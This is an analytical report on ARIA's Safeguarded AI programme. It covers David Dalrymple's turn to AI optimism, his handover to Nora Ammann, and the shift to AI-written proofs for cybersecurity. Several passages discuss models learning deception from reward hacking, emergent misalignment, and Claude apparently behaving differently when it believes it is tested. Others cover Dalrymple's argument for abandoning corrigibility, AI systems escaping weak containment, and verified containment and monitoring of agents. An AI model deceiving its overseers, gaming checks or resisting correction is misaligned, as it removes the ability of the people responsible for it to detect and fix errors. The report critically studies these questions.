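The Guardian also mentioned Dalrymple's work on safeguarding AI in energy networks. This was accurate, since SAGEflex was still running, but it reflected the older plan for certified AI to help operate the grid. After the change of course, ARIA's first priority for infrastructure such as power grids was to protect it from hackers. ARIA kept certified grid operation as a later possibility.

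### The case for funding guarantees anyway

Someone could have accepted all of Dalrymple's evidence and drawn the opposite conclusion. If AI is improving faster than expected and the science of reliability is late, a public agency has more reason to fund that science, especially where it would prevent rare disasters that companies have little incentive to avert. In his dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple himself called a remaining risk of 5% to 8% "unacceptable and worthy of more effort to reduce".

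ARIA's new plan also depends partly on how trustworthy AI is. A checker tests the AI agents' proofs, so people do not have to trust the agents blindly. But the agents also help people write specifications, where a deceptive agent could do harm. ARIA leaves open how much help it can get from AI that may not be aligned or reliable, and whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

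Still, the £18 million would not have bought guarantees about frontier models. It was meant to fund work on models of the world, proofs and small controllers until late 2027. Companies were likely to supply much of the modelling and proof skill, so it was sensible to move that part of the money to tools.

The objection is much stronger for controllers, because ARIA gave up its only organisation dedicated to learning how to train them with certificates, and companies had little reason to take over that work. ARIA could still return to the subject, since it is considering another applications call in 2027, the programme's final year.

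## January to July 2026: Dalrymple's lower estimate of the danger, and his departure

Within a month of his warning in The Guardian, Dalrymple published two long conversations in which he argued that AI would probably turn out well. Both appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, and are dated 26 and 29 January 2026 on his profile there, under the name davidad. In the second, he and Vals, the pseudonym of a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, discussed why Dalrymple now expected AI development to lead to systems that could end the acute risk period "in a broadly acceptable way". Dalrymple put the remaining risk at 5% to 8%, down from an estimate in the seventies in 2022.

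### From Go to language models

Dalrymple has changed his mind about the danger of AI twice. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he first read about superhuman machines at the age of eight, in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and assumed that very clever machines would also be very wise. In one of his first LessWrong comments, in about 2012, he wrote that he was not worried about AI risk.

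Dalrymple lost that confidence because of programs that play the board game Go. He named AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to Vals, but in the podcast he named its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which fits his argument better. AlphaGo was trained on a huge number of human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and became the stronger player. Dalrymple concluded that a machine could become brilliant at strategy without learning anything about people or having any aim beyond winning. A similar machine that was brilliant at cyberattacks could do great damage before a wiser one stopped it.

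His work on metaethics at Oxford stalled because he could not turn wisdom into a formula that a training process could optimise, so he went back to containment.

Large language models learn in the opposite order to AlphaGo Zero. Developers first train them on a large part of what people have written, and then train them to achieve goals. Dalrymple calls this order "extremely cruxy" for his optimism, meaning that he would change his mind if the order did not matter. He also questioned each new model to see whether it was becoming wise. He thought that none was, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3, but in 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be going in the right direction.

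He set out the resulting view in the first conversation, his *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects that aim to slow AI progress. Dalrymple still thinks that strategic skill can exist without morality. But he thinks the most efficient way to build a strategically capable system is to have it learn nearly every human concept and then make those concepts more coherent. Such a system would learn about goodness in the process, which would make alignment much easier than he had thought. He said that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models had "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good", meaning that they had come to understand it deeply rather than by rote.

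### What a natural abstraction is

A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently because the world makes it useful. The wheel is a good candidate, since any civilisation that moves heavy loads over flat ground would probably invent it. Driving on the left is not one, because driving on the right works equally well. Dalrymple's own example is the quadratic equation, which mathematicians in ancient China and Babylon both worked out. He thinks goodness is more like the quadratic equation than like a convention such as driving on the left.

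The difference matters when an AI goes beyond what people have taught it. If goodness is a natural abstraction, an AI that thinks harder about it should correct human mistakes, as a better mathematician would. But if goodness is mostly human custom, the AI has learned how people talk about morality, and nothing corrects it when its values start to drift.

Dalrymple's reasons for believing this are partly metaphysical. He thinks that every mathematically possible world exists, and that minds in some worlds simulate others. He argues that those minds would do best to favour ways of living that simulators elsewhere also favour, which makes them a kind of coalition even though they can never meet. Because members cannot use force on each other's worlds, the coalition's rules have to benefit everyone, and he equates those rules with what is good. A reader of the second dialogue called the theory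 "only a promissory note" and asked whether such a coalition would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term. Dalrymple also makes a more ordinary evolutionary argument that groups whose members care about each other cooperate better, so their norms spread. That may explain why many cultures value kindness within the group, but it gives less reason to expect kindness from an AI that does not need the group.

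Alfour objected that if morality were like calculus, people would have an agreed definition of it and whole classes of solved problems. Dalrymple replied that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He told Vals that physicists still disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, yet nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics. These replies show that disagreement does not refute him, but they are not evidence for his view. He made one prediction, that the classic moral dilemmas will be largely dissolved by 2032. He added that the solutions will take longer to become common knowledge, so the prediction will be hard to check.

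### Why he wants AI to improve itself

Dalrymple claims that current models are "in the right basin", borrowing a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A marble on the side of a bowl is in the bowl's basin because it will roll to the bottom if nobody touches it. Similarly, he thinks models that reflect on and improve themselves will more likely than not become better. He does not claim that current models are good enough to be put in charge of anything important.

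A toy calculation shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose a model makes the good choice with probability g, and its developers train the next model on the majority verdict of three copies that judge independently. The majority is right if all three copies are right or exactly two are, so the next model makes the good choice with probability

g³ + 3g²(1 − g)

A model that starts at 60% has a successor at about 65%, and the fifth generation is at 97%. If the model starts at 40%, its successor is at about 35% and the fifth generation is at 3%. The edge of the basin is at 50%, so the same process improves successors of a model that starts above that level and worsens successors of one that starts below it.

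Real models are more complicated, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote between them corrects less than this. Where the edge lies is also unknown. A long conversation with a model may give a fair idea of how it behaves today, but not of how close it is to the edge or what several rounds of self-improvement would do to it.

Vals pointed out that many researchers think the basin is small. Dalrymple agreed that an AI that learned only from rewards, as AlphaGo Zero did, would almost never end up there, because describing goodness might take billions of bits of information. But he thinks human writing contains those bits, along with a lot of rubbish. Since 2024, he said, companies have used models to produce better training text for the next models, and he expects this to separate the good material from the rest. He considers this practice an early form of self-improvement.

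He therefore wants self-improvement to go faster, which surprised people who knew him from his work on containment. Before 2025 he feared that it would increase dangerous abilities more quickly than moral ones. Now he thinks the models are good enough for the balance to have shifted. He also thinks stopping would itself be dangerous, because openly available methods have brought AI close to very harmful abilities in cyberattacks, biology and the manipulation of beliefs, and defenders will need trustworthy AI to keep up, for example to rewrite critical software with proofs. "It's too late now, the only way out is through", he told Alfour, though he thought a pause in 2023 would have been better.

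Vals answered that a pause would lower the risk under almost any view of how AI works, whereas acceleration would lower it only if Dalrymple is right about the basin. Vals also expected many people to doubt that open development is already so dangerous, given what a training run costs. Dalrymple is right that a pause would not recall models people have already downloaded. But faster progress at the leading companies also helps those behind them, since, as he said in July, open models keep the public frontier from falling far behind. His case for speed therefore holds only if defenders gain more from each advance than attackers do, and he himself said that the balance between attack and defence "is not great" at present.

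### What automatic scoring teaches

This argument depends heavily on how developers reward a model, which helps explain why Dalrymple came to oppose training on automatic checks. If a model happens to find a dishonest way to pass a check, it earns a reward and becomes more likely to try something similar, which earns more rewards. He described this as a feedback loop "towards being a deceptive mind".

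Dalrymple expects the dishonesty to spread beyond programming, because a language model doesn't keep programming separate from the rest of its behaviour. His evidence is a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. A model that researchers trained on insecure code also started to praise Hitler when asked about its favourite politician. He infers that models have an internal direction from evil to good, and that training on almost anything moves a model's whole character along it. He thinks human writing, on average, leaves a model slightly on the good side, and that feedback based on good principles then moves it further towards good, while crude tests pull it back.

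Emergent misalignment is evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but it supports pessimism about as well as optimism. If some bad programming examples can spoil a model's character, so can a careless company or a criminal who has downloaded the weights. It also does not establish that the good end of the scale is what Dalrymple means by Good. The good end could equally be the behaviour most human writers approve of.

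He also compared o3, which had a lot of automatically scored training, with Claude Opus 4.5, which he thought had relied more on AI feedback and seemed much closer to good. The comparison is suggestive, but the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. He said Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 then went in the wrong direction before Claude Fable 5 got "back on track". He blamed the decline on too much automatically scored training and expected the market to correct it, because "a misaligned product doesn't sell". But customers can only reject a model for deception they notice, and a more capable model may be better at hiding it.

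In July he allowed one possible exception, saying that a strict checker for proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, might be an acceptable source of rewards for AI systems at their current level of ability. This softens his break with what he said in November 2025 about training on ARIA's tools. He still expected stronger systems to find ways around such a checker, for instance by proving a subtly different theorem from the intended one.

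### Evidence that other people cannot check

In *Dialogue*, Alfour took the opposite position, that neither humans nor language models have discovered a natural abstraction of Good. He thought human morals work tolerably within ordinary experience and fail badly outside it. He also said that models regularly lied to him, and that he expected a society of a million Claudes to do the same. He thought a humane tone in conversation was a poor guide to how a system would use power, since most people would be terrible rulers too. Dalrymple agreed that a single ruler, human or AI, would be bad, but saw no reason why one copy of a model should gain much advantage over millions of others.

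They disagreed most about evidence. Dalrymple said that benchmarks capture goodness badly and question-and-answer tests do not capture it at all. He thought that some people who had spent more than 1,000 hours with language models, including himself, could get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He had regained his confidence in a natural abstraction of Good "as a result of talking to LLMs about it", and acknowledged that his earlier self would have found this very suspicious.

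Alfour argued that anyone who spends long enough with something starts to share its associations and tastes, however clever or detached they are. He compared it to spending 90% of one's time on the forums of a single ideology. Dalrymple advised people to insist on honesty and learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour thought this advice was harmful, because a person who pushes back on every lie until they can see no more may have taught the liar to lie better.

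Dalrymple replied that he still noticed subtle deceptions every day. He attributed them to brittle reinforcement learning and said he could perceive something much more truth-seeking underneath. That may be correct, but it makes his theory hard to test, because no conversation can count against it if honest answers are taken to reveal the model's underlying character and dishonest ones only flaws in its training.

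The same problem came up in July over a business simulation by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude was ruthless and OpenAI's GPT played fairly. Dalrymple said this was because Anthropic tells Claude during some of its training that it is in a test and that breaking things there is helpful, so Claude has learned that tests are games. He said he could not prove this. If he is right, Claude's good conduct depends partly on whether it thinks the situation is real, which is a serious weakness in a system that people want to trust with power.

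As a precaution, in late 2024 and again in 2025, he stopped using language models for a week and talked to other people about whether to continue. He thinks some people should avoid the models altogether, as a hedge against everyone being influenced in the same way. He told Alfour that he would have avoided them himself if he had cared only about the integrity of his own thinking.

Some of his readers thought that either Dalrymple was right and the hardest part of alignment was mostly solved, or he was wrong and language models had persuaded one of the field's most careful sceptics that they were safe, which would be alarming in itself. It is also possible that the conversations are real evidence that current models mean well, but that he put too much weight on it, as people do with subjects they love. Future models may also differ from current ones in ways that talking to current ones would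 not reveal.

A commenter under the first dialogue added that a model can know what is good and not care. Dalrymple partly addresses this by distinguishing between learning a concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone tries to prevent it. He claims only the first with much confidence. He compares today's models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam, and who will improve with practice. But the student wants to pass, and the dispute is about whether the models want to be good.

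In July he told The Cognitive Revolution that his evidence was "so empirical as opposed to rigorous that I can't even transfer the evidence". He told listeners not to adopt his view just because he sounded convinced, and suggested they spend about $50 on conversations with models to form their own impressions. But a listener who does this will get the same kind of evidence and run the same risk of being charmed. Better tests are possible. Alfour suggested putting models in many real moral situations and classifying what they do. Dalrymple himself proposed randomised trials that would place different AI agents in systems resembling high-stakes ones, and tools that would examine a model's internals to measure how coherent its values are.

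### A good heart and a wrong answer

Dalrymple's published view on 4 January was that nobody can assume AI systems are reliable, and by 26 January it was that the best of them understand goodness. These views are compatible because a system can be aligned without being reliable. In the dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple hoped people would learn to trust AI agents to "have their heart in the right place" without trusting them to "not make mistakes".

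When Alfour asked where he disagreed with others about the safe use of language models, Dalrymple said he agreed with them about critical tasks, because the models still often make mistakes. He was still working on tools for formal verification and would not let models run critical systems without them.

Regular deception is harder to reconcile with good intentions than mistakes are. Dalrymple answers that models behave worst when writing code, because developers train them for it with automatic rewards and then give them hostile instructions full of capital letters and threats. This is plausible for programming, but Alfour said that Claude Opus also deceived him in ordinary chats.

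His statements about control differ more. In The Guardian he worried that AI would outcompete people wherever they need to be dominant to keep control. In the second dialogue, he told Vals that it was an "anti-goal" for recognisably human beings to keep control of the long-term future. In July he called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable". He expected them to have no power even collectively in about a hundred years, and thought this was not necessarily bad.

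Part of the difference is timescale. The interview was about the next five years or so, and Dalrymple told Alfour that humanity should not delegate its agency away. He can consistently fear a chaotic loss of control in the 2030s and welcome an orderly transfer over the following century. In The Guardian, he also described what control requires without saying that people should keep it for ever.

But a newspaper reader would naturally have read it as a warning against losing control at all. The process he described in July is also much the same as the one that makes the January warning frightening, in which people hand over one decision after another because AI makes those decisions better. He now thinks this is "the right way for things to go" if the AI is wise. Whether a reader should hope for it or fear it therefore depends on the natural abstraction of Good, which he did not mention in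 any of the interview remarks that newspapers quoted.

### The handover

By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed Safeguarded AI to Nora Ammann. ARIA presented the change as an example of how fixed terms bring in new people and ideas, and did not connect it with his views about AI. His term did not oblige him to leave, since ARIA can extend it, and ARIA describes the move to technical adviser on the programme's page as his own decision. His change of mind may have contributed, but nothing ARIA has published establishes that it did.

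He still saw a use for the programme despite his new views. In January he told Vals that proofs help catch the mistakes and deceptions that remain in otherwise good models.

Nora Ammann was the obvious successor because she had helped run the programme since before its launch. In *New Executive Team & Board*, she explained that she was leaving PIBBSS, a research organisation she had co-founded and led since 2021, to become Safeguarded AI's technical specialist under Dalrymple, who had encouraged her to apply. Since she took over, the programme has concentrated on AI-written proofs for cybersecurity.

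Dalrymple now works on what he calls "alignment with awakening". He also uses other names for it, and says they are all loose descriptions rather than technical terms. He wants AI to resemble the bodhisattva, a being in Buddhism who acts for the benefit of everyone. Such an AI would serve people completely, but nobody could use it to do harm. He thinks companies could teach this fairly easily by giving models more of the texts that wisdom traditions value most. Much of his own work outside ARIA has been on system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

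This programme also requires giving up corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, which many safety researchers want as a safeguard. Dalrymple said in July that corrigibility "had its day", and that AI systems are now better than the average person at deciding whether they should do something. If he is right, obedience mainly lets bad people misuse good AI systems. But a company that takes his advice will have removed the easiest way to discover and correct the mistake if he is wrong.

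### Under 5%

By July his p(doom), his own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, was below 5%. He divided it into five dangers of roughly one percentage point each:

- **He is wrong about wisdom.** Intelligent systems may not converge on anything good.
- **People lose the competition for land.** Solar farms that power AI could become so much more profitable than food that people cannot afford enough ground to live on. He hopes that moving computers into space will prevent this.
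- **Somebody misuses AI to cause a catastrophe.** He thinks that killing everyone in this way would take an exceptionally bad biological weapon.
- **A country strikes first with military AI.** It believes that it has a decisive advantage, and the war destroys both sides.
- **Two powerful coalitions go to war.** Both get most things right but are violent, as some human religions have been.

Only the first of these is about AI having the wrong aims from the start, so that one percentage point has to cover most of what worried him in 2022. Suppose the chance of catastrophe goes back to 70% if he is wrong about wisdom. For this danger to contribute only one percentage point, the chance that he is wrong must be about 1 in 70, or 1.4%. He is also optimistic for other reasons, such as the close race between companies, which makes it harder for one AI to take over. But even if being wrong led to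 catastrophe only 20% of the time, he would have to be 95% sure of his theory, which is a lot of confidence to base on evidence he cannot show to anyone else.

A reader who gives Dalrymple a 20% chance of being wrong, assumes a 70% risk in that case and otherwise accepts his estimates for the other four dangers gets 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 4%, or about 17%. Andrew Critch, whose views on these questions Dalrymple considers closest to his own, also had an estimate between 70% and 80% in 2022. Dalrymple said Critch had since lowered his estimate to below 50%, partly because of their conversations, but by much less than Dalrymple had lowered his own.

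Dalrymple expects rogue AI to exist and ordinary models to betray their users occasionally, but his estimate is low because he is counting on a coalition of good AI systems to contain the rogue ones. He argues that good systems can cooperate because they have the same goals, while every rogue AI is "rogue in its own way". The good systems would still need to prove to each other that their software is safe, which gives ARIA's tools a new purpose. The original plan was for people to use proofs to guard against a powerful AI, whereas in the new plan AI systems use them to decide which other systems they can work with.

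To show that a few traitors would not matter, he imagined 20 AI systems that work together, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on any given day. If they defect independently, the chance that at least 11 of them do so on the same day is about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁸. But if all 20 share a flaw that appears on one day in 1,000, they will betray their users together about once every three years. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised this problem. Dalrymple thought that different system prompts would probably make the systems independent enough, and that different underlying models would help further. His result depends almost entirely on that independence, and models from different companies may not be very independent if they are trained on similar data by similar methods. He also acknowledged that he does not know how the coalition would get started.

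The 5% figure leaves out some bad futures. Dalrymple gave a 20% or 30% chance to a "somewhat dystopian concentration of power", in which humanity survives but a few people or organisations control far too much. He also did not think 5% was acceptable. If he could set one policy for the whole world, he would pause for about 12 years so that researchers could bring the risk down to around 2%. He does not campaign for this because he thinks governments and companies would never agree.

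## May to December 2026: AI-written proofs for cybersecurity

Nora Ammann published the second thesis of Safeguarded AI in May 2026, soon after she took over from Dalrymple. In it, she observes that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. She wants the agents to write mathematical proofs about the software too, so that a small, trusted program can check it. The programme is trying this first on software that protects computers from attack.

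According to ARIA, agents can write more in an hour than teams of people used to write in months, though the example it gives is less dramatic. In a test called MirrorCode, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biological data without help, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Reviewers would still struggle to keep up. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour would need two working weeks to read that much code, and may miss a line that lets an attacker in.

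### Why ARIA started with cybersecurity

AI has also made flaws in existing software much easier to find. In its call for proposals of 20 May 2026, ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which its developer, Mozilla, rated high-severity. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it.

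The pressure grew after the call. In *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities*, Stubbings (2026) described finding them with an open-source AI agent and explained how readers could run it on their own apps. In September, The Hacker News reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the level of cybersecurity skill that OpenAI classes as "Critical" (*Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs*, 2026).

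Attackers have an advantage even when defenders use the same tools. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the AI on each side independently finds 90% of them. The defender repairs 900, and the attacker finds 90 of the remaining 100. If both sides improve to 99%, the attacker still finds about 10, and one may be enough. The example somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because similar AI systems tend to find the same flaws, but it shows why repairing flaws one at a time may never be enough. ARIA would rather prove that a whole class of flaws is absent. It argues that attackers have the advantage only because of how people currently build software.

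ARIA makes this claim only for "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist entirely of data sent to a machine. This excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with a supplier's products. It also excludes physical side channels, such as a chip's power use, which can reveal secrets. By the estimates ARIA cites, pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the cost. Criminals would presumably also switch to the methods that still worked. ARIA's valuation of a robust solution, at a trillion pounds a year or more, does not account for this switch.

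### A database that demands proofs

Programmers usually keep code and proofs in text files. ARIA's planned database, which accepts a statement only with a valid proof, would instead store every program, specification and proof as a structured object, so that software can trace the dependencies between them. If an agent changes a function that 12 out of 10,000 theorems rely on, the checker would need to recheck only those 12. The database would also record dead ends, which could save other agents from repeating them.

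Each agent would work on its own copy of the database and share its changes later, so that many agents could search for proofs without waiting for each other. ARIA also wants the checker to run close to the AI model that proposes the proofs, because agents make progress by trial and error.

Many of the proofs would rely on certificates that AI finds and a small program checks. The certificate for the toy electricity grid was a danger score. For ordinary software, it is often an invariant, a statement that is true when the software starts and after every step it takes.

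If two programs share a bank account and each carries out ten steps, the computer can switch between them at any point, so the steps can run in 184,756 different orders. A third program of the same length raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. Nobody can test them all, but an invariant, a statement that stays true whichever step runs next, needs only one check for each step. That is 20 checks for two programs and 30 for three, and they cover every possible order.

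One example of an invariant is "the balance is never negative". The instruction "if the balance is at least £10, take out £10" preserves it, as long as the computer carries out the whole instruction at once. If the programmer has split it into a step that reads the balance and a step that takes the money, the second step fails the check, because the other program may have emptied the account in between. Testers often miss such bugs because they appear only when the timing is unlucky.

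Checking an invariant is easy, but finding a suitable one for a large program can take an expert months. ARIA wants AI to search for invariants and to train certificates for systems that contain neural networks. If the checker rejects a certificate, the database would save the counterexample for the next attempt.

The theory behind the toolkit has also advanced. ARIA's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers on combining Lyapunov functions, which are scores that show a system settles down. This problem arises when two grid regions are each stable alone but become unstable once a cable links them.

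### What is left for people to check

ARIA wants tools that help people audit the specifications by searching for strange cases a specification permits, pointing out hidden assumptions and recording where each decision came from. Other tools would help experts turn what they know into formal requirements by translating between diagrams, ordinary language and logic. ARIA intends these tools to let a few people supervise many more agents.

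This is probably the least certain part of the toolkit. Engineers can test whether a database accepts false theorems, but they have no comparable test of whether a person has understood a specification. A tool that shows a reviewer fifty unusual cases may lead the reviewer to think there are no others.

Outsiders also have to rely on the results. A regulator, for example, may need to check a proof about code that a company does not want to reveal. ARIA suggests adapting zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Because no proof can settle which risks are acceptable, ARIA is also funding research on how the people affected should decide.

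### HACMS: a drone and a helicopter under attack

ARIA's best evidence that verified software can withstand attackers comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that DARPA began by giving professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles, including a small commercial drone, and the vehicles' documents and source code. The attackers broke into every vehicle. They connected to the drone in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the drone themselves.

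Researchers spent the next 16 months rebuilding the drone's software, which came to about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in a new programming language that rules out common memory errors, and proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software never reads or writes memory that it should not.
- The drone ignores every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
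- Every valid message that reaches the drone eventually gets to the motor controller.

The third property doesn't cover jamming, which stops messages from arriving at all.

The attackers then had another six weeks, again with full access to the code and design, and could not break in. The comparison was fair because they had broken in under much the same conditions before. However, the rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware. The rebuilt drone also lacked some of the original's abilities, and had only about 80% of its satellite navigation between waypoints.

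The larger test used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that in 2013 the attackers got far enough into its computers to crash it or send it anywhere. In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. In flight, rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its main mission computer. They took over some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight.

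Nobody had verified all of the helicopter's software. The design relied on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that controls what each program can access. On the research drone, which had the same basic layout, engineers put the camera and wireless software in a sealed compartment. That compartment could reach the flight computer only through one small component that forwarded authenticated commands, so an attacker who took over the camera gained control of nothing else. Dalrymple's containment vessel for AI works on the same principle.

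HACMS also showed that companies could add this protection to existing machines, since Boeing's own engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, did most of the rebuilding. DARPA says the tools have since moved into parts of the US government and into defence and commercial industries. In 2023 the agency picked HACMS as its most impactful programme from ten years before, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

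Kathleen Fisher, first author on the 2017 paper, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. She did not start the change of course, because ARIA had already cancelled its machine-learning phase. In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), she calls formal methods "in some ways, the epitome of trust" but very hard to work with.

### 27 person-years for 9,300 lines

The work on seL4 shows how difficult verification is. ARIA puts it at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying the toolkit from the MirrorCode test would take 46 person-years, and the 80,000 lines on the HACMS drone would take more than 230. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

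The work also continues after the first proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August, more than two years after it had proved the kernel's basic correctness on them. Confidentiality means that no program can learn another's information without permission. In June the company verified a version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, such as those in cars. That proof covers RISC-V processors, and Proofcraft still has to adapt it for Arm. A company that updates its software every week couldn't work this way, so proofs that took little time and effort would be at least as useful for maintenance as for new products.

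The new thesis depends on AI removing most of this cost. ARIA's main figures come from "vericoding", a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications in which AI models had to write programs that provably met them. Success depended heavily on the language:

| Language | Tasks that AI models solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny finds much of the proof automatically, while Lean usually needs more of it written out. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so these figures understate what AI could do by the end of 2026.

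Even a high success rate on single tasks can be too low for a large product. If a component has 20 functions and a model has an 82% chance of verifying each one, its chance of verifying all 20 is only about 2%. With three independent attempts at each function, that chance rises to 89%. The checker rejects failed proofs, so they waste time and computing power but do not make the product unsafe. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a model that fails at a hard function will often fail again for the same reason.

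The benchmark also supplied a finished specification for every task. Engineers who verify a real product have to write the specification first, and the product's parts interact and change. The vericoding results make ARIA's plan plausible, but they don't show whether AI can do for a whole system what the seL4 team did by hand.

### Blue teams and a red team

ARIA offered £20 million to find out, through a funding call in which blue teams build and verify components and a red team tries to break into them.

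| | Blue teams | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| Funding for each | £2.5m to £3.5m | £2m to £3m |
| Agreement | Research funding | Service contract |
| Output | Working software with machine-checked proofs | A report on every attack, with evidence of any that succeeds |

Work proceeds in eight-week sprints. The blue teams build and verify for six weeks while the red team watches. The red team then attacks for a week, and in the last week the blue teams study the report and agree on the next target with ARIA. ARIA chose this schedule because AI is improving too quickly for anyone to predict what will be feasible a year later. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, and all are to finish by the end of November 2027.

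ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Seven sprints at that rate would cost £1.4 million, about half of a typical award. In the seL4 project, by contrast, the main expense was expert labour.

When choosing and judging projects, ARIA looks for components that protect many other systems or that attackers have to get past. A team must state exactly what it proves, what it assumes and which attacks it has in mind. It must use AI to do something that people could not have done alone in the time available. ARIA also wants a realistic plan for getting the work used, and may reassign the commercial rights if a team has taken no steps towards this within a year of finishing. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish the specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check the claims.

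ARIA's red team has only one week to attack the work of three to five blue teams, whereas the HACMS attackers had six weeks to attack a drone. The red team can prepare during the six weeks of building and has AI to help, but a component that survives will have passed a weaker test than the drone did. Real attackers have no time limit, so the evidence will be better if the red team returns to older components in later sprints.

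### Six possible targets

None of the six examples that ARIA gives of a suitable target is the firewall that Dalrymple had suggested in November 2025. Three of them are for network security:

- a server for TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic
- the outward-facing part of an SSH server, through which administrators control machines remotely
- the software that decides which devices may join a private network built with WireGuard, a tool for encrypted connections

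The proof checker is another weak point, since every other guarantee depends on it. A bug that lets through a false proof can do as much damage as a false axiom. ARIA expects AI systems to find such bugs, because they try so many proofs and their training rewards them for any that the checker accepts.

The remaining two examples would restrict what AI agents can do. In one, an agent can use only the files, tools and connections for which it holds an unforgeable permission, so a hijacked agent gains no new powers. In the other, everything an AI produces must pass a series of checks before it can have any effect, and a proof shows that the checks cannot be bypassed.

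This last design is a modest version of the original gatekeeper, which was supposed to establish that an output was safe. It would establish only that every output goes through the checks, which may still miss many dangerous commands. But this claim needs no model of the outside world, so critics' objections to the gatekeeper hardly apply to it.

Demand for such containment has grown. In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), after AI models got past weak barriers at several organisations and broke into outsiders' systems. They asked developers to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately, starting by cutting off internet access for AI with hacking skills. Disconnecting an agent works today but makes it much less useful. Verified containment might let developers reconnect some agents later, within limits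 they can state exactly.

### A verified firewall

A simple firewall shows what a proof of this kind covers. Suppose a water company lets its office computers read data from its pumps, but only one engineer's workstation may send the pumps commands. The firewall sits between the two networks and decides which messages to forward. The company wants a proof of three requirements:

1. The firewall forwards a message only if the rules allow it.
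2. It forwards every message that the rules allow. Without this, a firewall that blocked everything would pass.
3. No message can make the firewall write outside the memory reserved for incoming messages.

Attackers often take over machines by breaking the third requirement. Suppose every message starts with a 20-byte header that gives the length of the rest, and the programmer has reserved 1,500 bytes for each message. The program adds 20 to the stated length and rejects the message if the total exceeds 1,500. It stores the total in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535.

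An attacker sends a message with a stated length of 65,530. The total should be 65,550, but it wraps around to 14, so the program accepts the message and copies all of it into a space meant for 1,500 bytes. The surplus overwrites the memory that follows, which could hold the firewall's rules.

A proof of the third requirement would have to show that the total is never smaller than the stated length. That is false for the 20 lengths from 65,516 to 65,535, so the proof fails until the programmer changes the code to reject any stated length above 1,480 before adding anything. The proof then covers every possible message, so an attacker with a better AI still could not find a harmful message of this type.

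The attacker can still go after what the proof takes for granted:

| Assumption | How an attacker could get in |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the code correctly | A compiler bug creates a flaw that the source code does not have |
| Other programs on the machine cannot interfere | The attacker takes over one of them and changes the firewall's memory |
| The processor works as described | A hardware fault lets a program reach protected memory |
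| Only the engineer uses the engineer's workstation | The attacker tricks the engineer into installing malicious software, then sends commands that the rules allow |
| The pumps interpret messages as the firewall does | The attacker sends a message that the firewall reads as a request for data and a pump reads as a command |
| All traffic passes through the firewall | A maintenance modem connects a pump directly to the telephone network |

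Better proofs can remove some of these assumptions. CompCert comes with a proof that it translates code correctly, and seL4 can keep other programs out of the firewall's memory. But the seL4 proofs that Klein and colleagues describe do not cover timing, so a neighbouring program might still learn a secret key, much as the attacker learned the login program's password. ARIA would like to extend proofs to the processor. However, manufacturers typically describe what their processors do in hundreds of pages of prose, some of it ambiguous, which someone must first turn into mathematics.

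The model should cover how the pumps interpret messages. For example, an attacker might split a message into two overlapping pieces, with "read" in one and "write" at the same position in the other. If the firewall keeps "read" and the pump keeps "write", a forbidden command gets through even though the firewall behaved exactly as its designers described. Engineers can prevent this by including the pump in the model, or by having the firewall reassemble every message before forwarding it.

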